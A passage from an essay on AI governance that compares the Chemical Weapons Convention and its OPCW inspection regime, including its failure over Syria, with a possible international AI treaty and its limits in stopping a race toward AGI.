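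The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better record and fits the AI industry in some ways. Like AI, chemicals have many civilian uses, and private companies make most of them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit commercial plants as well as military sites, so companies have had to accept inspections while protecting their trade secrets. By July 2023, the convention's 193 members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, under OPCW supervision.

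The Chemical Weapons Convention has also failed badly in Syria, which joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. Members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria from stronger measures. An AI agency that depended on the same council would face American and Chinese vetoes as well. The convention's rule on challenge inspections is stronger than the one in MIRI's draft treaty, but no member had requested such an inspection by 2024, so nobody knows how well the rule would work against a powerful country.

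Chemical inspectors also have a simpler task, because they can take a sample and identify a nerve agent. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans weapons but leaves chemists free to advance their science. A similar agreement could ban AI systems that help people make biological weapons and let inspectors check companies' safeguards, but it would not stop those companies from racing to build AGI.
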